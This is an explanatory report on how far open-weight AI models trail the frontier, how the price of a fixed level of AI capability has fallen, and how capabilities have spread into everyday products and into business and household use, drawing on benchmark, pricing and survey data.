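A different index can give a very different lag for the same model. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. For each open-weight model that set a record among open models, it measures how many months earlier the first closed model with at least the same score came out. In June 2026, the best open-weight model, GLM-5.2, was 3.4 months behind. Earlier record-setters were 2.2 to 9.8 months behind.

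DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, has the widest of those gaps. Applying the same rule to ECI scores puts it only three and a half months behind. The Artificial Analysis index uses tests that are hard for today's models, and yaroslavvb warns that the oldest models all score so low on it that their order is noisy.

The lag also depends on which companies are compared with the leader. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. The trailing group in this comparison includes closed Chinese models but not American open-weight ones, such as Meta's Llama series, which led the open-weight field for part of that time. By early 2026, the leading open-weight models on the index were Chinese, so both lags now cover largely the same companies.

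In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a personal computer with a single top-end gaming graphics card, costing less than $2,500, could run models that matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months before. The real lag may be somewhat longer, because developers of small open models are more likely to tune them to particular benchmarks.

### GPT-4, o1 and GPT-5

A simpler measure is the time from a famous model's release until another model first equals its score. The table gives this for three OpenAI models, using the ECI scores that Epoch AI published in May 2026, which differ by a few tenths of a point from the later scores given above. "Small" here means roughly small enough to run on one gaming graphics card.

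| Model | First match by another company's closed model | First open-weight match | First small match | How far that first open-weight match trailed the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 11 months | 16 months (Llama 3.1 405B) | 21 months (Phi-4) | 1 month |
| o1 (December 2024) | 3 months | 7 months (Qwen3-235B Thinking) | 14–16 months (weights unconfirmed) | 3 months |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3 months | 8 months (Kimi K2.6) | None confirmed by May 2026 | 5 months |

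The last column counts from the day the frontier moved past the open-weight model's score, as Epoch AI does, but uses the strict rule for a match. This starting point accounts for much of the difference between the case studies and the averages. Meta reached GPT-4's level with Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, 16 months after GPT-4's release. But the frontier had barely moved for most of that time, and Llama also scored slightly higher than GPT-4o, which had led the index until the month before. Meta was therefore only one month behind the best model available.

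Most of GPT-4's lead over open-weight models was also a lead over other companies' closed models. None of those matched it for 11 months, and open-weight models took only about five months longer. With o1 and GPT-5, open-weight models again took four or five months longer than the closest closed rivals.

The strict rule also adds some time because it doesn't count near misses. Alibaba's Qwen2-72B missed GPT-4's score by a quarter of a point, six weeks before Llama passed it. An updated version of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 came within 0.7 points of o1 after five months, and GLM-5.1 came within a tenth of a point of GPT-5 two weeks before Kimi K2.6 passed it. All three misses are much smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. The lag also depends on which version of GPT-4 is used, since Llama 3 70B passed the lower-scoring June 2023 version ten months after that version came out.

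The dates for small models are harder to establish. Phi-4, a Microsoft model with about 15 billion parameters and public weights, clearly matched GPT-4, scoring five points higher. The two candidates for matching o1 are Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash and Qwen 3.6 Flash, from February and April 2026. Epoch AI's table describes Qwen 3.5 Flash as a hosted version of a 35-billion-parameter model, but doesn't list either Flash model as downloadable. The table also lists a 35-billion-parameter Qwen 3.6 model with open weights, released in April, but gives it no score.

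Missing scores could make these lags look too long. Another small model without an ECI score, Qwen3 30B, came out less than eight months after o1. In the data behind its gaming-card estimate, Epoch AI gives it 53 points on the Artificial Analysis index, one more than o1. It trailed o1 on the other three measures, including GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, where it scored 71 percent to o1's 75. So a small model had come close to o1 by the summer of 2025, in well under the 14 to 16 months shown in the table. The best small model with an ECI score was still about five points below GPT-5 in May 2026.

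### How rivals catch up

Published research is the most open route to catching up. The newsletter Interconnects traces one example, a design called Gated Delta Networks, which reduces the computation needed to handle long texts. Researchers, many of them at universities, introduced it in late 2024. By mid-2026, Moonshot AI had built a variant into Kimi K3, and Alibaba's latest Qwen models used a related design. Moonshot says K3's new architecture and training recipes together made training about 2.5 times as efficient as it was for the previous generation, K2.

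In Fast Company Middle East, Shayne Longpre, a doctoral researcher at MIT, attributes the shrinking gap to the growing share of work done after a model's initial training. Companies add reinforcement learning, finetune the model, or let it compute for longer on each answer. Anyone who has downloaded a good model's weights can do the same without paying for the original training run.

People who change jobs take unpublished knowledge with them, such as which experiments failed. This probably shortens the lag, but its effect is hard to separate from the effects of everything else a company does. AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* suggests that pretraining experience at an elite lab matters less once the largest gains come from later stages of training.

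Distillation is the most disputed way to catch up. A developer sends a stronger model many questions, collects its answers, and trains a weaker model to reproduce them. The weaker model thus learns from worked solutions that the stronger model may have needed long, expensive training to produce.

DeepSeek openly distilled its own R1 model. When it released R1 in January 2025, it also released smaller models trained on R1's answers. One of them, based on a Qwen model with 33 billion parameters, scored 62 percent on GPQA-Diamond, according to Epoch AI. Alibaba's own general-purpose Qwen2.5 model of that size had scored 47 percent four months earlier. At least on this test, the distilled model, which can run on a gaming graphics card, matched the best score of o1-mini, a smaller model that OpenAI had released four months earlier using its new reasoning method.

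Distilling a competitor's closed model is harder to document. AI Proem, citing industry contacts, describes a mixed approach in which a company first distils a model whose developer had spent $10 million on training data, then buys $1 million to $2 million of specialised data to fill the gaps. The company aims for 80 to 90 percent of the capability at a tenth to a fifth of the cost. This is hearsay about what companies hope to achieve, so it is weak evidence of what they actually gain.

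A rival can also build a comparable model largely through its own work. Meta matched GPT-4 this way with Llama 3.1 405B, which Epoch AI estimates took nearly twice as much training compute. Five months later, Microsoft trained Phi-4 with about one twenty-third of GPT-4's compute.

DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3 both came close to the frontier, but in different ways. R1 appeared four months after o1-preview, the first reasoning model, and scored four points higher on the ECI, though three points lower than the full o1. Interconnects attributes this to a very quick change of direction, which let DeepSeek release a reasoning model before many American companies. With no single new idea to copy, Moonshot built Kimi K3, announced in July 2026, by improving its data, architecture and training environments and making the model much larger, with 2.8 trillion parameters. K3 ranked third on the Artificial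 Analysis index, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

Interconnects concludes from K3's strength that distillation from American models contributed little. This is plausible, but strength alone is poor evidence for it because, as the newsletter also notes, a model trained by distillation can outperform the model it learned from. Moonshot's reported efficiency gains are better evidence, since a company can't get a new architecture by collecting another model's answers.

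### Less computing power

Chinese companies have caught up this far with much less compute. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai) combined. Gundlach and colleagues discuss an older estimate that better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 2.8 each year. At that rate, a company with a tenth of the compute would be more than two years behind, but the measured lag is a fraction of that.

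Part of the explanation is that total spending is a poor guide to spending on training. Interconnects points out that Chinese companies have had fewer customers, which left more of their hardware free for training. It also argues that following is cheaper than leading because the leader pays for the experiments that fail. In January 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 with about an eleventh of GPT-5's estimated training compute, although Epoch AI calls its estimate for GPT-5 speculative.

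The US government tightened its restrictions on chips and distillation in late 2026, too recently to affect any of these averages. A shortage of chips could lengthen the lag even if each new model were as good as before. Between releases, an open-weight model falls one day further behind with every day that the frontier advances. If the frontier moves steadily,

average lag = lag on release day + half the time between record-setting releases

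By the strict measure, Kimi K2.6 was five months behind the leader on the day it came out. If open-weight developers set a new record every three months and were always five months behind on release day, their average lag would be six and a half months. With six months between records, it would be eight months. A delay at one company matters little when several take turns setting the record, but chip restrictions would slow all the Chinese companies at once.

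If Interconnects is right about K3, limits on distillation would probably matter less for the strongest Chinese models. Small models depend more on distillation, but their developers can train them on answers from open-weight models such as R1, which no American company controls.

### Reasons to think the gap is wider

Epoch AI warns that its estimates probably understate the lag. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, perhaps because their developers work harder to raise the public scores. The index also leaves out models that lack enough public results, and the leading developers of closed models don't always release their best ones. For example, Anthropic's partners already had access to Claude Mythos Preview when Kimi K2.6 passed GPT-5.

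Tests outside the usual set tend to show longer lags. On a benchmark of visual reasoning about assembling IKEA furniture, Epoch AI found open-weight models about seven months behind, similar to their lag in computer security. Kimi K3 ranked high on a general index but fell well short of the leading US models in the joint security assessment by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and its British counterpart.

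Another Interconnects post suggests that the Artificial Analysis index has become somewhat unrepresentative of the frontier, making open models look closer than they are. Closed models keep getting good at valuable new tasks, which a benchmark can't measure until somebody adds them. The post predicts that open models will stay close in programming, because public code is plentiful and a computer can check the results.

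Given these objections, six months or more seems a better estimate of the general lag than three or four months, but none of them is evidence for a lag of several years. The longest case in the table, a small model matching GPT-4, took less than two years.

### Time to prepare

If a dangerous capability appears first in a few closed models and becomes widely available only later, the lag gives other people time to prepare. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, calls this interval an adaptation buffer in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. *Helen Toner*, an interview on the Cognitive Revolution podcast, describes it as the time between the first demonstration of a capability and wide access to it. Toner thinks using this time well is more realistic and less authoritarian than trying to stop the capability from spreading.

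The argument depends partly on how hard it is to stop capabilities from spreading. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* notes that controlling nuclear weapons has involved a treaty, an international agency, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Those controls were at least partly enforceable because the weapons need enriched uranium, but anyone can copy a file of model weights. Training a new frontier model does require scarce chips, so chip controls can at least delay the first open-weight model that matches the leader.

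In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given capability once it has spread to a given extent. For example, a software company could fix its weakest programs before attackers get a model that can exploit them. They argue that controlling which AI systems exist, and who gets them, becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows. Such controls block beneficial uses as well as harmful ones.

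How much time defenders have depends on the threat. An attacker who can rent a large server needs only the first open-weight model that matches the leader, which took 7 to 16 months to appear in the three cases above. An attacker who needs a model small enough to run on a private computer may have to wait longer. Defenders should plan for a short lag rather than an average one. If they need six months and the average lag is six months, they could be too late about half the time.

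Interconnects calls the lag a "natural buffer" but considers it very short, whether it is three, six or nine months. It also warns that heavy restrictions on open-weight models would make people think the problem was solved, when the restrictions had only delayed it slightly. The buffer doesn't help if a company keeps a new capability secret, because nobody outside knows what to prepare for. Closed models can also be misused from the start, since users can sometimes get around their safeguards.

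Defenders' preparation can also help attackers. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Mozilla had published the fixes in its code but had not yet sent them to users. In that situation, defenders have only the time between publishing a fix and installing it on users' computers, no matter how long the open-weight model took to arrive.

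## What a fixed level of capability costs

Price records are better evidence of when a capability gets cheap than how long rivals take to catch up, because a rival that matches a famous model may charge just as much. But AI has at least three kinds of price. The price of a fixed level of capability, such as GPT-4's score on a science test, has fallen extremely fast. The price of using the best available model has often risen. The price of a finished task also depends on how often the model fails and what it costs to check the work.

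Companies that build on a model usually pay by the token. According to the investment firm BOND, 100 tokens come to about 75 words. Providers charge one rate for the tokens a customer sends and a higher one for the tokens the model writes:

cost of one attempt = input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price

GPT-4 cost $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens, according to *Higher Performance, Lower Prices*. At those prices, a 1,000-token question with a 500-token answer cost 6 cents. The cost of an answer also depends on how many tokens the model writes, so it can rise even when the price per token falls. If a reasoning model with the same prices wrote 20,000 tokens of working before giving the same answer, the total would be $1.26.

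### Estimates of the fall

In 2025 Epoch AI took the scores of well-known models on six benchmarks and tracked the price per token of the cheapest later models that did at least as well. Depending on the benchmark and the score, the price fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year. The price of matching GPT-4's score on GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, fell 40-fold a year.

The 900-fold figure appears to come from the price of matching GPT-4o's score on the same test. That price fell about 60-fold in seven months, from $7.50 per million tokens in May 2024 to $0.12 in December. The trend is based on only four models, and the drop reaches 900-fold only when extrapolated to a full year. Epoch AI itself doubted that the fastest declines would last.

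A different study led by Hans Gundlach of MIT priced whole benchmarks instead of single tokens, which allows for the long answers of reasoning models. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, multiplied the tokens each model used by the lowest price any provider charged. They then fitted this equation to prices from April 2024 to November 2025:

log(price of running the benchmark) = β₀ + β₁ × (log-odds of the score) + β₂ × time

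β₂ is the price trend for a constant score. The researchers left out any model that an earlier one had beaten on both price and score. Among the remaining models, the price of a given score fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on GPQA-Diamond (90 percent interval 2.4 to 11.5) and 11.7 on competition mathematics (5.3 to 25.9). The estimate for the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified was 4.7, but its interval is so wide that the price may not have fallen at all.

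*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarizes the newest estimate, from September 2026. Epoch AI tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks over three years and found that it fell by an average of 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. It fell 7- to 10-fold a year on games and 16- to 19-fold in mathematics.

| Study | What stays constant | Price measured | Fall per year |
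|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Benchmark score | Per token | 9- to 900-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Benchmark score | Whole benchmark | 5- to 12-fold |
| Roodman and Bye | Benchmark score | Per question or game | 13-fold |

The age of a capability explains some of the spread in estimates. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a newly reached score falls 66 percent a quarter at first (75-fold a year), but only 32 percent a quarter two years later (4.7-fold a year). Gundlach and colleagues found that costs fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of GPQA-Diamond scores and 1.7-fold a year for the lowest. A study of recent, high scores will therefore find a faster decline than a study of old, low ones.

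Token prices fall much more slowly if the level of capability isn't held constant. In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) groups models by market tier and finds that prices halve every 1.10 years for economy models (a 1.9-fold fall per year) and every 1.55 years for mid-tier models (1.6-fold). But an economy model from 2026 can do far more than one from 2023, so most of the gain went into better models at similar prices.

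A benchmark score may also overstate how well a cheap model replaces an expensive one. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) notes that small models trained by distillation do especially well on benchmarks and seem more brittle elsewhere. It estimates that the cost of a fixed level of capability generally falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. For a recently reached capability, around tenfold seems a reasonable estimate if benchmark scores are an acceptable measure of capability.

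### From o3 to GPT-5.6 Luna

OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75 percent on GPQA-Diamond at a cost of about $300 per thousand questions. In mid-2026 the company's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for about 40 cents per thousand. Roodman and Bye calculate that the cost fell 725-fold.

The 75 percent seems to be a score corrected for guessing. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* gives the threshold as 81.25 percent, which is what someone would get by knowing three-quarters of the answers and guessing the rest from four options. Sources differ on the starting date. Roodman and Bye say OpenAI released o3 on January 31, 2025, just under 18 months before Luna, but Epoch AI's capabilities index lists it under April 16. Counting from the later date, the drop took about 15 months.

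Some of the drop may come from a single price cut. The investor Tunguz reports that OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80 percent in the summer of 2026, and thinks it was either an attempt to win customers or the result of a breakthrough in costs. If the $0.0004 already includes this cut, a question would have cost about $0.002 before it, and the drop from o3 would have been 145-fold, which is close to the usual pattern. If the quarterly decline slows evenly from 66 to 32 percent over two years, the price falls a little over a hundredfold in the first 18 months.

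### Why the price falls

Open-weight models make it possible to separate price declines due to better technology from those due to thinner profit margins. Any company can host an open-weight model, so hosts can't charge much more than their costs. Gundlach and colleagues therefore treat the fall in open-weight prices as technical progress. They divide it by the fall in hardware prices and attribute the remainder to algorithms. If closed models' prices fall faster, they attribute the difference to competition. Their estimates for open-weight models and for all models together give the following yearly factors, which multiply to the total.

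| Cause | GPQA-Diamond | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Better algorithms | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Cheaper hardware | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Competition on margins | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Total | 5.3 | 11.7 |

The estimate for algorithms is about the same on both tests. The estimate for competition is much less certain, because the intervals for open-weight models and for all models overlap. That estimate would also include any technical advance that only closed developers had.

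"Algorithms" here includes smaller models. A model with fewer active parameters does less computation per token, so a small model that matches a big one is cheaper to run. Phi-4, the small Microsoft model that beat GPT-4's score, cost $0.12 per million tokens in December 2024. GPT-4 had cost $37.50 at launch, by Epoch AI's average of input and output prices.

A model can also reach the answer with fewer tokens. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve 27 percent of FrontierMath, a collection of hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Its tokens were roughly three times as expensive, so the total cost fell only about threefold. That is equivalent to a fivefold drop per year.

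Better training lets a small model replace a large one. Ho and colleagues estimate that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. They compared models of different sizes within the same Llama family to see how much extra compute raises capability, then attributed the rest of the frontier's rise to better methods. Their estimate ranged from 1-fold to 50-fold depending on the family, so sixfold is only a rough central figure.

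MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls 16- to 60-fold a year, based on the models that reached each level with the least compute. This estimate includes improvements made after the initial training run, which the older estimate of about threefold a year mostly left out.

Outsiders' estimates of algorithmic progress may be too low. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had dominated recent growth in capabilities. He reported that most Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, and that public estimates of their compute had typically been too high. If outsiders overestimate the compute behind new models, they underestimate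 how much the methods improved. Kaplan was describing his own company's models, though, and other developers may have relied more on compute.

Hardware has contributed less. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that AI chip performance per dollar has grown 49 percent a year since 2023. On a logarithmic scale, that accounts for about 15 percent of a 13-fold fall. The gains came in spurts. Performance per dollar barely improved until mid-2024, then doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

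A shortage of memory chips could push hardware costs up. In December 2026, Android Authority reported an estimate by the market researcher IDC that supply agreements and AI orders were taking about half of available memory capacity. But if the price of a given capability keeps falling 13-fold a year, doubling hardware costs would cancel only about three months of the decline.

Companies may also be selling below cost. One reader of Roodman and Bye's article suggested that the curve would be much flatter if AI companies' losses were added to the price. This is a fair objection to the level of prices but a weaker one to the trend, because selling at half of cost halves the price only once. Subsidies would have to keep growing to produce a 13-fold fall every year.

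### The best model and the finished task

While old capabilities got cheaper, the cost of running whichever model held a benchmark's record rose 3- to 18-fold a year, according to Gundlach and colleagues. They had only five to seven record-holders per benchmark, so the range is rough. Both trends can hold at once. If computation becomes ten times cheaper but the next improvement needs a hundred times as much of it, the best result costs ten times as much as before. In late 2024, for example, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its strongest version of o3 on a set of visual puzzles.

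Part of the progress in benchmark scores reflects higher spending. On GPQA-Diamond, scores rose about half as fast when Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of running the test constant. The effect was smaller for programming and mathematics.

Some list prices have gone up too. Tunguz reports that the output price of Google's flagship Gemini model rose from $1.50 to $12 per million tokens over four generations. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Claude Mythos cost about five times as much as earlier models, perhaps because it is about five times larger.

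Customers also use far more tokens. According to IMD, a business school, Uber used up its 2026 AI budget in four months after 5,000 engineers adopted a coding agent that cost $500 to $2,000 per person per month. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, was doubling about every month in the autumn of 2026. OpenAI's researchers are not typical customers, but both cases show that a bill can grow while the price of a given capability falls.

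For someone who wants a job done, the relevant price includes failures and checking. If a person checks every attempt and the model tries again after each failure,

cost of a finished task = (cost of one attempt + cost of checking it) ÷ success rate

Suppose an attempt costs $0.50, checking it costs $10, and half of the attempts succeed. Each finished task then costs $21 on average. If the model becomes ten times cheaper, the task still costs $20.10. A better model that succeeds 75 percent of the time would lower the cost to $16, even at $2 an attempt. When checking is expensive, this is a good reason to pay for the best model. Because a cheaper model doesn't make checking cheaper, another reader of Roodman and Bye's article expects the full cost of dependable work to fall much more slowly than 13-fold a year.

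Some evidence suggests that longer tasks are becoming affordable too. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, limited the cost of using AI on a task relative to the cost of a human doing it. The length of task that AI could complete doubled about every three months, even under the tightest limits. However, AI may have succeeded mostly on the cheaper tasks of each length, which would make the result look better than it is.

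### Cheap capabilities and a lasting lead

In 2023 Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown published a simple model of this situation in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. When chips get cheaper and training methods improve, more developers can afford to reach a given level of performance (the "access effect"), and every developer gets more performance from the same budget (the "performance effect"). The developer with the most money can use that gain to reach new capabilities first.

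Suppose a dollar buys ten times as much effective training every year, and each tenfold increase adds 10 points to a model's score. The tenfold figure is close to the combined gain of about ninefold from multiplying Ho and colleagues' sixfold gain from better methods by the gain from cheaper chips.

| Year | Cost of training a 100-point model | Score with $1 billion | Score with $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
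| 0 | $1 billion | 100 | 80 |
| 1 | $100 million | 110 | 90 |
| 2 | $10 million | 120 | 100 |

After two years, the smaller developer can build what only the larger one could build before, at a hundredth of the original cost, but it is still 20 points behind the larger developer. If the larger developer also increases its budget, the gap widens.

The largest developers are spending more on compute. Anthropic spent $433 million on it in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Ho and colleagues estimate that a developer whose training compute never grew would gain about 0.3 units a year on their capability scale, while the frontier gained 0.55. By that estimate, better methods alone would produce a little over half of the frontier's annual progress.

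The illustration shows followers lagging longer than most have in practice. It leaves out distillation and other ways of learning from a competitor. It also assumes that everyone gets the same improvements at the same time, but a leader that keeps its methods secret can stay ahead for longer.

The companies with the most capable models can also offer the lowest prices. Tabarrok (2026) argues in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that open models threaten the leading companies less than they seem to, because those companies' newer models are also cheaper to run at any given level of capability. GPT-5.6 Luna, a very cheap closed model, supports this argument. But in November 2025, Gundlach and colleagues found that open-weight models offered much of the best value at low and middle prices, while closed models mostly led at the highest scores. Luna alone doesn't show that this pattern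 has changed for good.

### Competition, margins and switching

Hosting for open-weight models comes closest to being a commodity, because several companies sell access to the same model and differ mainly in price and speed. The investment firm a16z argued in 2024 that this competition had lowered profit margins and prices.

By contrast, Gundlach and colleagues found only one case in their data of a company changing the token price of an existing closed model. Customers usually got a lower price by moving to a newer model, often from the same company, whereas the price of wheat changes from day to day while the product stays the same. OpenAI departed from this pattern when it cut the price of Luna. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* reports that the three largest AI companies moved toward price competition within weeks of one another in the summer of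 2026.

Buyers still pay a large premium for the best models. Tunguz finds that the premium tier costs 13 times as much as the value tier for a fifth more intelligence. The intelligence scale has no natural zero, so "a fifth" means little, but the price difference suggests that customers don't regard the models as interchangeable. But the premium for any particular capability is short-lived. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) concludes that a company can't easily keep a market advantage with a fixed level of capability, so it has to keep improving its models or offer something else, such as better integration with other software.

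Tom's Hardware suggests that falling prices will weaken customers' loyalty, since a cheaper and better service is always a few weeks or months away, but it gives no figures on how many customers leave. Andrey Fradkin's 2025 study of OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, found that apps commonly use several models at once. Some new models mainly took customers from competitors, while others mainly brought in new demand. A commodity market requires easy switching, but Fradkin's results also suggest that customers choose different models for different purposes, which would let a provider charge more than its cheapest rival. Switching is unusually easy on OpenRouter, so a company that has built one provider's model into its own systems may be slower to leave.

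Despite the price declines, every layer of the industry that supplies AI models, such as chipmaking, had record revenue in 2026, according to Wing's *Who Makes Money When Inference Gets 10x Cheaper?* That is evidence of strong demand but not of high margins, because revenue can rise even if each sale makes almost no profit. It is also better evidence about the suppliers of AI companies than about the companies that sell the models.

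## How capabilities reach everyday software

Record revenue shows that customers are buying AI, but not how many people use it or which capabilities they use. Machine translation, image generation, coding assistance and reasoning models all went from research results to products that millions of people have, and the dates of each stage are known.

### Four capabilities, stage by stage

Neural networks became serious rivals to older translation methods in September 2014, when a Google team reported that its network had beaten a standard statistical system at translating English into French. The Chinese search company Baidu put the method into its free online translator in 2015. Google followed in September 2016, starting with Chinese to English. By November it had switched eight language pairs to neural networks, and these made up more than a third of all Google Translate requests. The service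 already had more than 500 million users. They didn't have to pay, choose a model or learn anything new, and many probably noticed only that the translations read better.

Image generation took longer to reach the public. OpenAI presented DALL-E, which makes pictures from written descriptions, in January 2021 but didn't release it. In July 2022 the company began selling access to DALL-E 2, and a competitor, Midjourney, opened its service to everyone. Stable Diffusion, a free open-weight model, came out the next month, and Microsoft added an image generator to its Bing search engine in March 2023. When OpenAI built a better generator into ChatGPT in March 2025, more than 130 million people tried it within about a week. By July, images and other media accounted for about 7 percent of ChatGPT messages, up from 2 percent a year earlier.

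GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, opened a preview of its AI coding assistant, Copilot, in June 2021, about a week before OpenAI published a paper on Codex, the model behind it. Codex solved 29 percent of a set of short programming problems on the first attempt. A year after the preview, GitHub started charging $10 a month for Copilot, and from November 2022 anyone could get code from ChatGPT for free. By mid-2025, about half of the professional developers in a survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, were using AI tools every day.

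In September 2024, OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1-preview, and released it to ChatGPT subscribers the same day. Free reasoning models arrived the following January, when DeepSeek released R1 and OpenAI gave free users a small model called o3-mini. But people had to select these models, and few did. Before GPT-5, 7 percent of paying users and fewer than 1 percent of free users chose a reasoning model on a given day, according to figures that Arvind Narayanan discussed with the publisher O'Reilly. GPT-5, released in August 2025, could switch to reasoning without the user selecting it. Within days, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reported that daily use of reasoning models had risen to 7 percent of free users and 24 percent of subscribers to the $20 plan.

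| Capability | Strong research result | First product | Free or built in | Regular use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural translation | September 2014 | 2015 (Baidu) | 2015 (Baidu) | November 2016 |
| Image generation | January 2021 | July 2022 | August 2022 (Stable Diffusion) | About mid-2025 |
| Coding assistance | June–July 2021 | June 2021 (preview) | November 2022 (ChatGPT) | By mid-2025 |
| Reasoning models | September 2024 | September 2024 | January 2025 (R1, o3-mini) | From August 2025, for a minority |

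The wait between a research result and a product has shortened, from about a year for translation and 18 months for images to nothing for coding assistance and reasoning. Part of this change is only apparent, because a company that keeps its research secret until the product is ready will always appear to have gone from result to product in a day. The wait can still be long. When OpenAI announced its Mathematical Olympiad result in July 2025, it said it would not release a model that strong for many months, and Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview off general sale.

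The time from research result to regular use shows no clear trend. It was about two years for translation, at least four for images, up to four for coding, and about one for reasoning if use by 7 percent of free users counts as regular. These figures are only roughly comparable because each comes from a different kind of record. In the two fastest cases, translation and reasoning, Google and OpenAI replaced the model inside a product people already used, so users didn't have to decide to adopt anything. That seems to have mattered more than whether the capability appeared in 2014 or 2024.

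### Personal agents

A personal agent does things for its owner, such as sending email or buying groceries, and can keep working while the owner is away. OpenAI launched its agents, called Dots, in September 2026. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI's Dots AI Agents Were A $100 Feature* reports that customers at first needed a $100-a-month subscription. Engadget's *OpenAI is testing Dots personal agents* (2026) reports that on November 19 the company began testing Dots with a small number of people on the $20 plan. OpenAI opened Dots to everyone on that plan on December 2.

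The price of access therefore fell by four-fifths in under three months. It fell because OpenAI added Dots to a cheaper plan, so the drop is weak evidence of what an agent costs to run. A free version may be some way off. Engadget's *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users* reports that OpenAI had nothing specific to share about free accounts. iAfrica's *OpenAI Opens Its Dots AI Agent to ChatGPT Plus Subscribers* puts ChatGPT's audience at 1.2 billion people a week, of whom more than 100 million pay. At most about one user in eleven or twelve could therefore have a Dot, and there are no public figures on how many do.

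Meta's competing agent, Muse, has a larger reported audience. According to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts in a month and a half. That figure doesn't show how many of them used Muse more than once. Compared with the earlier cases, personal agents reached a mass-market price very soon after launch, but no public evidence yet shows that people use them regularly.

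### Surveys of businesses and households

The Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey is the main official record of AI use by American businesses. It collects answers every two weeks from a nationally representative sample of businesses with employees. The bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17 and 20 percent of businesses used AI from mid-December 2025 to early May 2026, and that between 20 and 23 percent expected to use it within six months.

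This survey shows a large jump in AI use that comes mostly from a change in the question. Until October 2025, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms*, the survey asked whether the business had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". In November the Census Bureau changed this to AI use in any business function. A bakery whose owner writes advertisements with ChatGPT could reasonably have answered no to the old question, because advertising isn't part of making bread, but should answer yes to the new one. The official share rose from about 9 percent in mid-2025 to about 18 percent that winter. Poleg charts the two wordings as separate lines so that readers don't mistake the change for growth.

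Ramp, a company that sells corporate cards and expense software, had argued for months that the old Census question missed most AI use. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* (2026) puts the share of businesses using AI at 46.6 percent, based on what businesses spend. Ramp's customers aren't a random sample of American businesses, though, and the measure counts any business with a single paid subscription but misses those whose staff use only free tools. The new Census question probably gives the better estimate for businesses as a whole, but Ramp was right that the old one was too narrow.

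The measured rate of AI use also depends on whether every firm counts equally. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, found that 18 percent of firms used AI in at least one business function between November 2025 and January 2026. When they weighted firms by number of employees, the figure rose to 32 percent, so firms using AI had, on average, about twice as many employees as firms that didn't. Many of the employees at firms using AI may never have used it themselves.

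Businesses have been fairly good at predicting their own adoption. According to the Federal Reserve (2026), about 9 percent planned at the start of 2025 to use AI within six months, and about that many were using it by the end of June. In the winter survey, 22 percent expected to use AI within six months. By early May, at most 20 percent were using it, so adoption was growing by a few points a year or a little faster. At that pace, most American businesses would still not be using AI in 2030.

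Surveys of individuals find much higher use. The Federal Reserve compares the Census figures with the Real-Time Population Survey, a national online survey of working-age adults. The survey explains generative AI, with ChatGPT as an example, and asks people whether they use it for their job or outside work. In August 2024, about 40 percent of adults used it, but according to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, this came to only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours because most people used it infrequently. The survey's estimates for August 2025 were about 55 percent of adults and 5 to 6 percent of work hours.

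These results can all be true. A person who asks a chatbot for a recipe counts as a user in the household survey but not in the business survey. An employee who uses a personal account at work might also be missing from the business survey, because the manager who fills it in may not know about it.

### Usage logs

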